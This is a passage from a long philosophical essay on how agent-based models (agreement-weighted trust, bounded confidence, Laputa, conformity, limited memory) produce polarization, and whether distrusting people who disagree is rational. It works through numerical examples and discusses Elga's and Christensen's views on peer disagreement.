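Davis's replication confirms that factions form, but it does not test how strongly the beliefs line up, because he published a picture of one run and did not calculate correlations. He colored the agents using a method set to find eight clusters, so the eight colors do not show that there were eight factions.

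A reader who commented on the post noticed that the order in which agents hear reports affects their conclusions, which would not happen under ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose Jill starts at .3 on a single question, m is 2, and two colleagues at .6 and .8 each report seven successes in ten. If she hears the colleague at .6 first, she moves to .45, which is close enough to the second colleague for her to learn from that report too, and she ends at .56. If she hears the colleague at .8 first, she ignores that report and ends at .45. She hears the same evidence either way, but she starts testing the new action only if she hears the colleague at .6 first.

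### Ideology and other common causes

A more familiar explanation is that one underlying factor shapes people's views on many subjects. Weatherall and O'Connor discuss the cognitive scientist George Lakoff, who argues that American conservatives think of government as a strict father and progressives think of it as a nurturing parent. On his account, gun control, taxation and the environment are really the same issue. Other researchers point to personality traits, such as authoritarianism or discomfort with uncertainty.

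Weatherall and O'Connor's model shows only that factions could form without such causes, and they do not deny that such causes exist. They also warn against calling any package of beliefs an ideology just because the same people hold it, since that would describe the pattern without explaining it.

If trust alone caused beliefs to line up, separate societies should often end up with different combinations of beliefs, whereas a shared cause should produce similar combinations in many places. Enke (2020) reports evidence for a shared cause: policy views line up in strikingly similar ways throughout the Western world. Enke attributes part of this to moral universalism, the extent to which people are as altruistic and trusting toward strangers as toward those close to them. Differences in universalism help explain why the left and the right each support some kinds of government spending and oppose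 others. But Western countries influence one another, so similar combinations could have spread between them.

The pattern weakens outside the West. In *Are Cultural and Economic Conservatism Positively Correlated?*, Malka, Lelkes and Soto (2017) found in surveys from 99 nations that the familiar left–right package was uncommon. People with right-wing cultural views were more often to the left on economics. This is evidence against a single cause that produces the same package everywhere. It doesn't show that packages are accidental, because chance should produce both combinations about equally often. Trust may hold a society's factions together while something else makes some packages more likely than others.

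### Questions that are linked

Weatherall and O'Connor assume that the answer to one question is no evidence about the answer to the other. Many real questions are related. Climate change and vaccine safety belong to different sciences, but someone's view of both may depend on how reliable they think scientific institutions are. Beliefs about the two should then correlate even if nobody judges evidence by who supplied it.

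*Change My View?* (2026), by the philosopher David Freeborn, models agents who receive the same evidence, agree on how reliable it is, and agree on how their beliefs depend on one another. They differ only in their starting credences, but the evidence can still push their beliefs in opposite directions.

In a simple version of one of Freeborn's examples, everyone agrees that a barometer is either always right or always wrong, and sees it indicate low pressure. So either the pressure is low and the barometer works, or the pressure is not low and the barometer is faulty. Someone who began with credences of .6 in low pressure and .7 in a working barometer now has a credence of .78 in both. Someone who began at .4 and .3 now has a credence of .22 in both. They have moved apart on both questions, and anyone who knows a person's view of the pressure can now predict that person's view of the barometer.

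Evidence about the link itself can have the same effect. Danenberg (2025), in *Bayesian Polarization*, describes two people considering economic and immigration policy. One gives the liberal answer a probability of 5/8 on each issue, and the other gives it 3/8. They then learn that the right answers are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which. The first person's credence in the liberal answer rises to 3/4 on both issues, and the second person's falls to 1/4. With two issues and two possible answers to each, this is essentially the only kind of public evidence that can make two Bayesians diverge permanently on both issues. The split lasts only because the evidence never settles which pair of answers is right.

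Freeborn found that as agents' individual beliefs spread out, their overall pictures of the world should grow closer on average, because the agents increasingly agree on which beliefs go together. This does not hold for every piece of evidence. In Danenberg's example, the two people's probabilities for the fully liberal package start 1/4 apart and end 1/2 apart.

*The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) separates two ways that opposed packages of beliefs can form, through links between the beliefs and through judgments about sources. One way to tell them apart would be to hide who produced the evidence, which should weaken packages that depend on distrust of sources but not those that depend on links between beliefs.

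In practice, the two may reinforce each other. *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics* (2026) models people who form beliefs through contact with others and adjust them to fit together, and arbitrary associations appear. Distrust could link two unrelated beliefs, and people might then come to think the link makes sense. If so, they would move further apart even when they all accepted the same evidence, as Danenberg's pair does.

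None of this explains why people can often predict which package they will adopt. A standard Bayesian's current credence must equal the probability-weighted average of the credences they might later hold. Danenberg's first person satisfies this rule. If that person had been equally likely to learn that exactly one of the liberal answers was right, their credence would have moved to 1/2 instead of 3/4 in that case, and the average of the two is the original 5/8.

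In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst describes someone who breaks the Bayesian rule that present credence should equal expected future credence. Nathan has no political opinions and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the conservative claims about abortion and guns are either both true or both false. He knows he will probably join one of the two parties soon, with at least a 40 percent chance for each, and he expects that joining either would make him at least 70 percent sure of its answers to both questions. His expected future credence that the claims are both true or both false is therefore at least 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent, but his present credence is 50 percent. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that differences in trust, including those in O'Connor and Weatherall's model, cannot make such predictable shifts rational by standard Bayesian rules.

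## Which other rules of trust split a community, and which do not?

O'Connor and Weatherall's agents share data, and each trusts another agent less the further apart their credences are. In other models, agents may exchange opinions or bare assertions instead of data, and may judge a source by its record or by what it says. In some, agents trust everyone and the community still splits.

### Averaging with people who nearly agree

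Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, study agents who share only their opinions. Each opinion is a number, such as an expert's estimate of some quantity. In every round, all agents update at once, each replacing its opinion with the average of all opinions within a fixed distance of it, including its own. Modelers call this rule "bounded confidence".

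Suppose six agents start at equal intervals from 0 to 1, and each listens to anyone no more than .2 away.

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | .20 | .40 | .60 | .80 | 1 |
| 1 | .10 | .20 | .40 | .60 | .80 | .90 |
| 4 | .23 | .29 | .42 | .58 | .71 | .77 |
| 5 | .31 | .31 | .38 | .62 | .69 | .69 |
| 6 | .33 | .33 | .33 | .67 | .67 | .67 |

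The outermost agents move first, because they have neighbors on only one side. As they move inward, opinions cluster near each end. By round 4, two agents below agent 3 are close enough to influence it but only one above is, so agent 3 moves down while agent 4 moves up. That leaves them .24 apart, and neither influences the other again. Without agent 6, the other five would have agreed on .40 after six rounds.

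Hegselmann and Krause ran the rule with 625 agents and random starting opinions. From one such set of opinions, a threshold of .01 left 38 separate opinions, .15 left two camps and .25 produced consensus, all within 15 rounds. Averages over many runs followed the same pattern.

This model has no fact for opinions to be right or wrong about, so the camp at .33 is not mistaken. The model may suit disputes about values or taste, but it cannot explain why a group would keep a false belief despite the evidence.

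Hegselmann and Krause also describe a split that occurs because trust fades too quickly, however close the opinions are at the start. One agent never changes its mind. A second agent gives the first a weight of 1/t in round t and keeps the remaining weight for its own opinion. Although its trust in the first agent keeps shrinking, the second agent still ends up agreeing with it. If the weight is 1/t² instead, the second agent's opinion gets only halfway to the first's.

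### A weak pull toward the truth

Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, added a true value that attracts some or all of the agents:

new opinion = α × truth + (1 − α) × average of the opinions within reach

α is the strength of the pull, which represents an agent's ability to learn directly from the world. Hegselmann and Krause proved that if every agent is subject to some pull, however weak, all the agents end up at the truth. They call this the Funnel theorem.

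If everyone's pull toward the truth is at least α, the largest error in the group shrinks by at least a share α in every round. This is because an average of opinions can't be further from the truth than the worst opinion in it, and the pull then removes at least a share α of the remaining error. With a pull of 1 percent, the largest error falls to less than a hundredth of its original size within 459 rounds. If the truth were .6, the camps at .33 and .67 would both end up there, even if they went on ignoring each other for some time.

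The result is weaker when some agents are not pulled toward the truth. Kurz and Rambau (2014), in *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics*, proved that the agents who are pulled still all reach the truth, as long as the pull never falls below some fixed strength. The other agents can draw them away from the truth for a long time, though, and may never reach it themselves. An agent with no pull keeps its opinion if no other agent's opinion is close enough to influence it.

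O'Connor and Weatherall point out that agents in the Hegselmann–Krause model can never give up on a theory that may be true. Even a weak pull toward the truth is enough to prevent a split in that model, because the pull continues whatever an agent believes and whomever it ignores. In O'Connor and Weatherall's own model, agents who favor A learn about B only from other people. Distrust can cut off that evidence, so a community can split even while some members keep producing evidence that B is better. The Funnel theorem is therefore reassuring only about disputes in which everyone keeps getting some evidence of their own.

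### Judging a source by what it says

The philosophers Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson developed Laputa, a simulation program in which agents learn whom to trust. Olsson (2013), in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*, describes how it works. The agents want to know whether a claim, p, is true. In each round:

1. An agent may make an inquiry of its own, such as an experiment, which points to p or to not-p.
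2. An agent who is confident enough may tell its neighbors "p" or "not-p". It does not pass on any evidence.
3. A listener revises its credence in p, giving the message more weight the more reliable it thinks the source is.
4. The listener also revises its trust in the source. Trust rises if the source said something the listener already thought likely, and falls if the source said something the listener thought unlikely.

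Reliability here means the chance that what a source says is right. A listener doesn't know this chance, so it spreads its belief over the possible values, and its trust, t, is the average. If its credence in p is c and the source says "p", then:

new credence = c × t / [c × t + (1 − c) × (1 − t)]

When t is .5, the message has no effect. Laputa allows anti-updating when t is below .5, because the listener then thinks the source is wrong more often than right, so hearing "p" lowers its credence in p.

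Suppose Nora has a credence of .8 in p and Omar has a credence of .2. Both think a source is equally likely to be right 90 percent or 30 percent of the time, so both start with a trust of .6. The source then says "p" three times.

| | Nora's credence | Nora's trust | Omar's credence | Omar's trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | .80 | .60 | .20 | .60 |
| After the first message | .86 | .70 | .27 | .48 |
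| After the second | .93 | .79 | .26 | .41 |
| After the third | .98 | .85 | .19 | .36 |

The first message persuades Omar slightly, but it also makes him suspicious of the source. From then on, each message pushes him the other way. He and Nora started with the same trust in the source and heard the same messages, yet they end up further apart on both questions.

The split between these two people, who both seem perfectly rational, depends on a simplification: at every step, Laputa treats the truth of p and the reliability of the source as unrelated. After the first message they are related, because a source that says "p" is more likely to be reliable if p is true. A listener who kept track of this would consider the messages together. On Omar's assumptions, the chance of hearing "p" twice is .45 if p is true and .25 if it is false, so two messages should raise his credence from .20 to .31.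 Laputa's second update instead lowers it to .26.

The same problem affects an example in Olsson (2020), *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*. Mary's credence in p is .75 and John's is .25. Both think the source is probably no better than a coin toss, and as likely to be somewhat biased as somewhat reliable. In Laputa, their credences begin to diverge when the source reports p a second time. If they kept track of the link, their credences would never change, because a source they regard this way is as likely to keep reporting p when p is false as when it is true.

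In Olsson's second version, which does not need the simplification, John starts with a trust of .46 and Mary with a trust of .54. They diverge at the first message, as Bayes' rule requires, and after 20 rounds they are almost certain of opposite answers. But they disagreed about the source from the beginning, so the example doesn't explain how such a disagreement could arise.

### How often Laputa's agents split

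Olsson first simulated 1,000 groups whose members mostly trusted one another, leaned slightly toward p and made no inquiries. After ten rounds, the groups had not divided, and nearly everyone was certain of p. Groups divided when trust did not match reliability, either because honest people distrusted one another or because people trusted colleagues who tended to say the opposite of what they believed.

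In *Polarization in Groups of Bayesian Agents*, Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018) tested 285 kinds of group, varying what the agents believed at the start and how much they trusted their own inquiries and one another. Every kind polarized to some degree, and most polarized as far as the measure allowed. Groups that began undecided ended in two equal camps, one certain of p and the other certain of not-p.

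Pallavicini and colleagues then looked for the cause. Groups still split, though more slowly, when agents could not revise their trust. They also split when agents had to make a new inquiry before repeating a message. The researchers concluded that the agents did not respond properly to "higher-order evidence", meaning evidence about how well one is reasoning. Laputa's agents may lower their trust in a colleague who disagrees with them, but never in their own inquiries.

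Olsson replies that groups can split even when nobody makes inquiries, in which case it makes no difference how much agents trust their own inquiries. He attributes the splits to how agents respond to expected and surprising messages, together with the possibility that a source is biased toward falsehood. This explanation fits the test in which trust stayed fixed. An agent who starts with a trust below .5 in a colleague will treat everything that colleague says as evidence for the opposite, even without revising its trust. However, Pallavicini and colleagues collected the results of that test by hand, so those results are less solid than the main ones.

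Olsson also argues that a split can leave a group more accurate on average. If John's credence in the truth starts at .10 and Mary's at .75, their average is .425. Once they reach opposite extremes, their average rises to .5. But only Mary has become more accurate, and John is now certain of something false.

### Splits among people who trust one another

Some models produce a split without any distrust. The philosopher Daniel Singer and colleagues simulated groups whose members exchange reasons. Each reason has a weight for or against a view, and an agent adds up the weights to decide what to think. According to Penn Today's *Polarization can happen even when rational people listen to each other*, the group does not split if everyone shares all their reasons and forgets none, since they all end up with the same reasons.

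When people have limited memory, whether a group splits depends on what they forget. Suppose there are three reasons on each side, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and each person can remember only three of the six. If people first forget reasons against their own view, someone who leans in favor may end up with all three reasons in favor, and an opponent with all three against. If they forget the weakest reasons first, both keep the strongest reason on each side, and their views are much closer. In Singer's simulations, groups split when agents first forgot reasons that conflicted with their current view, but not when they forgot at random or forgot the weakest reasons first.

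O'Connor and Weatherall note that the agents do not get these reasons by testing their beliefs, and that those beliefs are neither true nor false. The model explains how people can hear the same arguments and remember different ones, but not whether regular exposure to the facts would bring them back into agreement.

Pressure to conform can also split a community. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) begin *Conformity in Scientific Networks* with cases from medicine. In one, Charles Maitland, an eighteenth-century physician, knew that variolation, an early form of inoculation, protected people from smallpox, but he was reluctant to perform it in front of other English physicians.

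In their model, agents share data and accept all of it, but they also like to do what their neighbors do. The value an agent expects from an action is:

k × (neighbors taking that action − neighbors taking the other) + expected success rate

The number k measures how strongly people wish to conform. Suppose a doctor's five colleagues in a close group use treatment A, and her one contact outside the group uses B. She has learned from this contact's results that B works 55 percent of the time and A only 50 percent. Switching to B would raise her expected success by .05 but lower her payoff from conformity by 8k, so she stays with A unless k is below about .006. If she stays, she runs no trials of B, and her colleagues never see the evidence that convinced her.

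This kind of split happens only in networks with cliques. When two cliques were joined by a single link, 25 to 50 percent of runs ended in a lasting split once k was large enough. No runs split in a complete network, because everyone sees the same evidence and feels the same pressure. Conformity therefore cannot explain the splits that distrust produced in complete networks.

Conformity more often produced agreement on the wrong action than a split. In random networks of ten agents, with B succeeding 55 percent of the time, 96 percent of communities reached a true consensus when k was 0. When k was .1, everyone took the better action in 55 percent of runs and the worse one in 44 percent, and 1 percent of runs ended in a split. When k was 1, all the agents took the same action in 99 percent of runs, but they all believed that action was the better one in only about 16 percent of runs.

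### Judging the evidence instead of the source

People may also trust a result according to how well it fits what they already think. O'Connor and Weatherall consider this less justifiable than judging the result by its source, and it can more easily cause harm.

Suppose B's success rate is either .6 or .4, and a doubter has credence .3 that B is better. He ignores 60 percent of the effect of any good news about B but accepts all bad news in full. He hears of a trial with seven successes in ten and then one with three in ten. The two results cancel out, so a fair listener would end at .3, but this doubter ends at .14. A believer who started at .7, heard the results in the opposite order and ignored 60 percent of the effect of bad news would end at .86.

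Unlike agreement-weighted trust, a rule based on fit can cause a lasting split even if agents give every report some weight. Suppose B succeeds 60 percent of the time and a strong doubter hears about one trial at a time. If he discards more than about 38 percent of the effect of each success, he will tend to become more and more certain that B is worse. Successes outnumber failures by three to two, but after this discount they no longer outweigh the failures.

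Agents can have good reason to judge sources by their results. Holman and Bruner (2015), in *The Problem of Intransigently Biased Agents*, added an agent to Zollman's model whose results always favor one side, much as a company's research might. This agent kept the honest ones from ever settling on the truth. One remedy was to let the honest agents choose whom to trust based on how well other agents' results fit their own beliefs. But this works well only if those beliefs are roughly right, since a community that is already wrong could use the same rule to shut out the agents who are right.

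Agents can also accept that a result is real but disagree about what it means. *Scientific Disagreements and the Diagnosticity of Evidence* (Michelini and colleagues, 2023) simulated scientists who differ over how strongly the same evidence supports a hypothesis. Their disagreement did not always split the community, but a split became more likely as they shared more data. If two people disagree about whether a result supports a hypothesis or counts against it, more results of the same kind will move them further apart.

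### Trust based on past success

Trust can depend on results instead of agreement. In *Self-Assembling Networks*, Barrett, Mohseni and Skyrms simulate agents who become more likely to return to a source after its advice has worked. This learning forms networks in which agents can be much more successful than they would be alone.

A rule like this should work against the splits described earlier. Suppose Karl, who doubts that B is better, chose his advisers by how their patients fared. Ian's patients recover more often, so Karl would start listening to Ian even though they disagree. His trust would depend on recovery rates, which are higher with B, rather than on his own opinion of B.

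The rule works only if people can see who succeeded. A doctor may know within weeks whether a patient has recovered, but someone who predicts a rare disaster may wait decades to find out whether they were right. People must also agree on how to measure success. If Karl hears about the recoveries of Ian's patients only from Ian, and doubts what Ian tells him, the reports won't lead him to trust Ian more.

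### When only one side distrusts the other

In O'Connor and Weatherall's model, distrust depends on the distance between two agents' beliefs, so any two agents distrust each other equally. Hegselmann and Krause also let agents listen further in one direction than in the other. Suppose everyone listens to opinions up to .15 above their own but only .05 below. An agent at .4 hears one at .5 and moves to .45, while the agent at .5 stays put. They can now hear each other, and they meet at .475. They still reach agreement, but the agent who listened less has moved only .025, while the other has moved .075.

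When agents share evidence, one-sided distrust mostly hurts those who practice it. In *Epistemic Advantage on the Margin* (2023), Jingyi Wu simulates a dominant group that ignores or devalues what a marginalized group reports, while the marginalized group listens to everyone. The marginalized group comes out ahead in several ways. It has more evidence to learn from, and because the two groups experiment more independently, they are less likely to abandon a good option together. Zollman lists ignoring certain subcommunities as one way to keep a group exploring, but warns that such methods slow agreement and that some are especially likely to polarize a community.

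A lasting split is possible if the dominant group ignores the other completely. The dominant group might give up on B after a run of bad luck and never find out that B is better, while the marginalized group keeps testing B and learns that it is. Because trust here depends on group membership rather than belief, the split could arise even if the two groups began with the same opinions.

### What the splitting models have in common

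| Rule or model | What agents share | What sets trust | Is there a truth to find? | Does a lasting split follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement-weighted trust | Trial results | Distance between credences | Yes | Often, if trust can reach zero |
| Bounded confidence | Opinions | Distance between opinions | No | Yes, if the threshold is low |
| Bounded confidence with a pull | Opinions | Distance between opinions | Yes | No, if everyone feels the pull |
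| Laputa | Assertions | How plausible a source's messages seem | Yes | Very often |
| Limited memory | Reasons | Agents trust everyone | No | Yes, if agents forget opposing reasons first |
| Conformity | Trial results | Agents trust everyone | Yes | Sometimes, in networks with cliques |
| Fit with one's own view | Trial results | How welcome the result is | Yes | It can, even if agents ignore nothing completely |
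| Past success | Advice | How well earlier advice worked | Yes | Unlikely, if success is easy to see |
| One-sided distrust | Trial results | Group membership | Yes | It can, if one group ignores the other completely |

Zollman compares bounded confidence and Laputa with an older model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which agents copy neighbors who already resemble them. In all three, agents form separate communities with high trust inside and low trust between them. Laputa's agents separate because they try to learn who is reliable, while agents in the other two models are built to favor those like themselves.

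The memory and conformity models do not fit this description, because their agents trust everyone. But in these models, as in the others that have a truth to find or at least a balance of reasons, information that could change someone's mind has no lasting effect. Under agreement-weighted trust, Karl hears Ian's results and ignores them. In Laputa, Omar takes a message as evidence for the opposite. An agent with limited memory accepts an opposing reason and later forgets it, and the doctor under pressure to conform accepts the evidence but does not act on it.

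These causes should have different effects in a real dispute. If forgetting causes the split, people will struggle to recall the other side's best arguments. If conformity causes it, some will agree with the other side in private. If distrust causes it, people may know the other side's evidence well and still doubt those who produced it.

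## Is it rational to trust people less because they disagree?

Jill doubts Ian's results only because his opinion of the treatment is far from hers. Philosophers who study disagreement have worked out in some detail when a person's dissent is a good reason to think less of their judgment, and Jill's rule meets only some of their conditions.

### The case for the rule

Scientists can't accept every report they hear, because some researchers are careless and a few are dishonest. Weatherall and O'Connor describe one rule of thumb, trusting people who have been right before. A scientist can judge who has been right only by her own beliefs. Weatherall (2025) calls this way of choosing whom to trust "reasonable and common" in science.

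O'Connor and Weatherall give the example of an Uncle Matt who says he has documents proving that Hillary Clinton had 46 journalists killed. If Uncle Matt also believes that quartz in the ground will align your aura, you have good reason to take his documents less seriously. Likewise, a scientist who accepted data from known quacks would be irresponsible.

A hypothetical example shows when the rule works. A doctor answers 80 percent of yes-or-no medical questions correctly. Her new colleague is equally likely to be a good doctor, who is right 90 percent of the time, or a quack, who is right half the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, she will disagree with a good doctor on 26 percent of questions and with a quack on 50 percent. One disagreement should therefore lower her estimate of the chance that the colleague is good from 50 percent to 34 percent. Three disagreements on separate questions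 should lower it to 12 percent.

This method is only as good as her own judgment. If she were right just half the time, she would disagree equally often with good doctors and quacks, so disagreement would not help her tell them apart. O'Connor and Weatherall's agents begin in this position, because their starting credences are random. You can judge Uncle Matt by his views on quartz because you have good grounds for your own, whereas Jill has no such grounds for her starting credence of .3.

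### Elga on peers and connected questions

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view of disagreements between peers. Elga defines your peer on a question as someone you think is as likely as you to be the one who is wrong if the two of you disagree about it. On the equal weight view, when you do disagree, you should still think you are both equally likely to be wrong.

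Elga's argument uses an example about horse races. You and a friend judge the winners of a long series of close races without learning the official results. Suppose you could reasonably be 70 percent confident in your own verdict whenever you disagreed. After 20 disagreements, you would be about 95 percent confident that you had been right more often than your friend, although all you had learned was that the two of you disagreed. Elga calls this reasoning "bootstrapping" and considers it absurd, even for someone who really is the better judge.

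When there is only one question, Jill's rule comes close to bootstrapping. She has no earlier reason to think Ian is a worse doctor than she is, but she begins to doubt his results just because he thinks more highly of B than she does.

Disagreement on several connected questions is different, because it can give one person reason to trust another less on a related question. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these, so even if she sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she has grounds to expect that Beth will get it wrong. She can therefore consider Beth clever, honest and well informed without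 counting her as a peer on abortion.

If Beth has been wrong often enough on the related questions, Ann should even become more confident when Beth disagrees with her. This resembles anti-updating, and here it follows from the view that people should give their peers' opinions the same weight as their own.

Elga's argument gives some support to the model with several questions, but the model would need two changes to fit it. First, Ann's low opinion of Beth should extend only to related matters. Elga notes that someone may be your peer in arithmetic but not on euthanasia. Weatherall and O'Connor's questions are unrelated, so a mistake about one is a reason for distrust on another only if it reveals some general fault.

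Second, the distance between two people should leave out the question in dispute. Lena and Max, whose credences differed by .60 on one question and .40 on another, ignored each other completely when m was 1.5. If their trust on each question depended only on their gap on the other question, Max would give Lena's results on the first question 40 percent of their full effect, and Lena would give his results on the second 10 percent.

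Elga considers the complaint that this amounts to listening only to people who already agree with you. He replies that you should still listen to an opponent's arguments with an open mind, because the equal weight view concerns only how much the bare fact of disagreement should change your opinion. He adds that most people differ from their friends on only some related questions, so they should defer to those friends more than they usually do.

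A harder objection is that Ann should not assume she is correct about souls and rights, since Beth disputes her views on those too. Perhaps she should treat the whole cluster of questions as one large disagreement and judge Beth without relying on any of it. Elga replies that Ann would then have to set aside so much of her outlook that she would have no definite opinion of Beth. She could not judge Beth by her skill at mathematics, for example, because Ann's views about which skills make someone good at ethics are also part of the cluster.

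That reply means Ann doesn't have to suspend judgment, but it doesn't show that her low opinion of Beth is correct. Beth can say the same things about Ann, so two people who follow Elga's advice could distrust each other indefinitely.

### Judging a source without using the disputed belief

Jill seems to break a principle called Independence, which Christensen states in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*. Under this principle, when you decide how much weight to give someone's belief about a claim, you should not rely on the reasoning that led you to your own belief about it. Otherwise, you could dismiss any number of experts by saying that the claim is true, so they must be wrong. Christensen argues that Independence separates conciliationists, who think that disagreement should often make people much less confident, from their opponents.

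In Christensen's main example, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic split a restaurant bill. One calculates a share of $43 and the other $45. The first should become much less confident in $43, and even most critics of conciliationism accept this.

The critics prefer a version in which the first friend works out the bill on paper, checks it several times with a calculator and gets $43 every time. The other says she has been just as careful and got $45. Most people feel that the first friend should hardly change his confidence in $43, which suggests that he may treat his own answer as a reason to trust her less after all.

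Christensen thinks he has a better reason to doubt his friend. Two careful, sincere people would almost never get different answers to such an easy sum, so something odd has probably happened. He knows that he isn't joking, drunk or pretending to check, but he can't be as sure about his friend. This reasoning doesn't depend on the answer being $43, because he could have worked it out before seeing the bill.

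The philosopher Thomas Kelly objects that Independence requires people to disregard evidence. In one of his cases, two peers examine evidence that supports a credence of .2, but one arrives at .2 and the other at .8. If they split the difference, both end up at .5, even though one had read the evidence correctly. Christensen replies that .5 may be the right response to the disagreement without being equally rational for both. The second person has still misread the original evidence and should have corrected that mistake too.

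Another case that Christensen adapts from Kelly is closer to Weatherall and O'Connor's model. A student in a meteorology seminar finds that he and a stranger disagree about one claim, then another, and eventually a huge list of mostly unrelated claims. It seems too much to ask that he lose confidence in his views on all of them.

A student who disagrees with a stranger about ten true-or-false claims in a row can trust the stranger less without assuming that any of his own answers are right. Suppose a reliable student is right about 90 percent of such claims and an unreliable one about 50 percent. Based on his past grades, the student is 95 percent sure that he is reliable, but he is only 70 percent sure that the stranger is. Two reliable students would disagree on 18 percent of the claims, so ten disagreements in a row make it almost certain that at least one of them is unreliable. His confidence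 in the stranger should fall from 70 to about 10 percent, and his confidence in himself from 95 to 85 percent.

Disagreement can therefore justify distrust when you have a separate reason to trust yourself more. If the student had started out 95 percent sure of both, he should have ended up about 49 percent sure of each. O'Connor and Weatherall's agents are like the student in this second case, because they are all equally reliable and none has special evidence about itself. Yet an agent that disagrees with everyone else still trusts its own results completely.

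Independence may need refining. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) presents counterexamples to Christensen's version and proposes one that avoids them. But the exact wording doesn't matter in Jill's case, because her credence in B is her only reason for doubting Ian.

She might answer that Independence is about other people's beliefs, whereas Ian is giving her data. But that makes her position harder to defend, because she can think he is too optimistic about B and still accept that he counted seven recoveries correctly.

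### When the order of reports matters

If two people begin with the same credence and receive the same evidence, even in different orders, most philosophers would expect them to end up with the same credence. Bayes' rule guarantees this, but with agreement-weighted trust the order of the evidence can change the final credence, as the earlier example of Jill and her two colleagues showed.

The problem appears even among people who start in agreement. Suppose m is 2, B's success rate is either .6 or .4, and a listener and two colleagues all start at .5. Each colleague treats one patient with B. One patient recovers and the other does not, so the two results should cancel out.

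| | After the first report | Discount on the second report | After the second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, then failure | .60 | .20 | .52 |
| Failure, then success | .40 | .20 | .48 |

The listener fully believes whichever colleague speaks first. That report moves her .1 away from the other colleague, so she discounts the second report by 20 percent. She ends at .52 and uses B if she hears about the success first, but ends at .48 and uses A if she hears about the failure first. She never comes close to ignoring either colleague, so capping the discount below 1 would not solve the problem.

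Fixing every discount at the start of the round would keep the order of reports within that round from mattering. Both colleagues begin at distance 0, so the listener would believe both reports and return to .5. But the order in which results arrive over several rounds could still matter, because each round's results change the distances used in the next.

The effect might seem likely to be much larger for a listener who is about to ignore someone. Suppose a doctor whose credence that B is better is .501 hears from two colleagues who are both certain that it is. One had a single success in ten trials of B, and the other had none. It looks as though the first report she hears will push her credence below .5, so that she ignores the second colleague.

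Under the formula, however, she ends at about .500002 in either order. At a distance of .499, she discards 99.8 percent of the first report's effect. If she hears about the single success first, she moves only from .501 to .50007, which leaves her barely within range of the second colleague. Order matters more at moderate distances, where a report has enough effect to change whom the listener trusts next.

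### What a Bayesian would have to believe

O'Connor and Weatherall mention that one can defend any single update by working backward from their formula to beliefs about Ian's reporting habits that would lead Jill to the same answer by Bayes' rule.

For example, suppose, following Davis's reading of the discount, w, that Jill thinks there is a probability w that Ian invents his results, and that invented results follow the pattern she would have expected from real ones. Bayes' rule then gives exactly the simple form of the trust rule. When Jill's credence is .3 and Ian's is .6, she updates like a Bayesian who thinks there is a 60 percent chance that he invents his results.

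The table compares Jill, who follows the trust rule, with a Bayesian who starts with the same suspicion and thinks that Ian either always invents his results or never does. Ian reports seven successes in ten both times, and Jill and the Bayesian first differ at the second report.

| | Jill's credence | Jill's discount | The Bayesian's credence | The Bayesian's suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | .30 | .60 | .30 | .60 |
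| After the first report | .45 | .86 | .45 | .60 |
| After the second | .50 | .94 | .63 | .47 |

The Bayesian becomes less suspicious, because two good results in a row are more likely from a treatment that works than from invented numbers. Jill instead becomes more suspicious, because Ian's credence has risen to .88 and then to .97. But it rose because he believed the results he gave her, as an honest doctor would, so his growing confidence gives her no new reason to doubt him.

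Complete distrust is even harder to defend. On this reading, a discount of 1 means being certain that the source invents everything. A split can last only if someone reaches that point, and Karl does so after Ian's first report, but nothing in the model justifies his certainty.

### Distrusting people who are honest

Davis's *Comment on "Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization"* identifies the same problem. Weatherall and O'Connor say that the rule is defensible for each agent but makes the community less accurate. Davis asks what "defensible" means here. Ignoring people whose beliefs differ from yours makes sense if they produce misleading evidence. In the model they don't, and agents go wrong because their trust doesn't match how trustworthy the others are.

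Ian's beliefs are some distance from Jill's, and on the Bayesian reading she behaves as if 60 percent of people who differ from her that much invent their results, although none in her community do.

Readers who commented on the post pointed out that full trust is also dangerous. One argued that because people have limited means of checking who is honest, they may have to choose between factions and naivety, and naivety could be worse. If most people start out wrong on three questions and everyone believes everyone, the whole community may settle on three false answers, whereas factions would leave at least some people with the true ones. The same reader guessed that some strategies could cope with a fair amount of dishonesty but would be slow.

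A single dishonest source can do a lot of damage. Suppose B is the worse treatment, with a success rate of .4, but a company reports seven successes in every ten trials. Each of its reports has four more successes than failures, while an honest batch of ten has, on average, two more failures than successes. It therefore takes two honest researchers to cancel out the company, and a community with only one would tend to become increasingly confident in B.

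O'Connor and Weatherall give the real example of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which tobacco companies set up in 1954, supposedly to study the health effects of smoking. The committee selectively shared misleading results, much like the biased agent in Holman and Bruner's model.

Agreement-weighted trust is a poor defense against such a source. If m is 2 and the company claims to be certain that B is better, a doctor whose credence in B is .3 ignores its reports, but a doctor at .6 still gives them 20 percent of their full effect. The rule protects people who already doubt B but not those who favor it. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest that scientists could instead become wary of sources whose data persistently differ from most other people's. This is harder to do, but trust would then depend on the source's evidence rather than on what the listener already believes.

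Neither side thinks people should believe everything they hear. Weatherall and O'Connor say that their model does not recommend blind trust, and that the harm comes from mistrusting others who are also trying to find the truth. Davis's point still stands, because an agent in the model cannot tell such people from the company.

### Can sensible individuals make a foolish group?

O'Connor and Weatherall present their result as a case where what makes sense for an individual is bad for the group. They refer to the independence thesis, which is unrelated to Christensen's principle. *The Independence Thesis* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2011) defines it as the claim that rational individuals can form irrational groups, and that irrational individuals can form rational ones.

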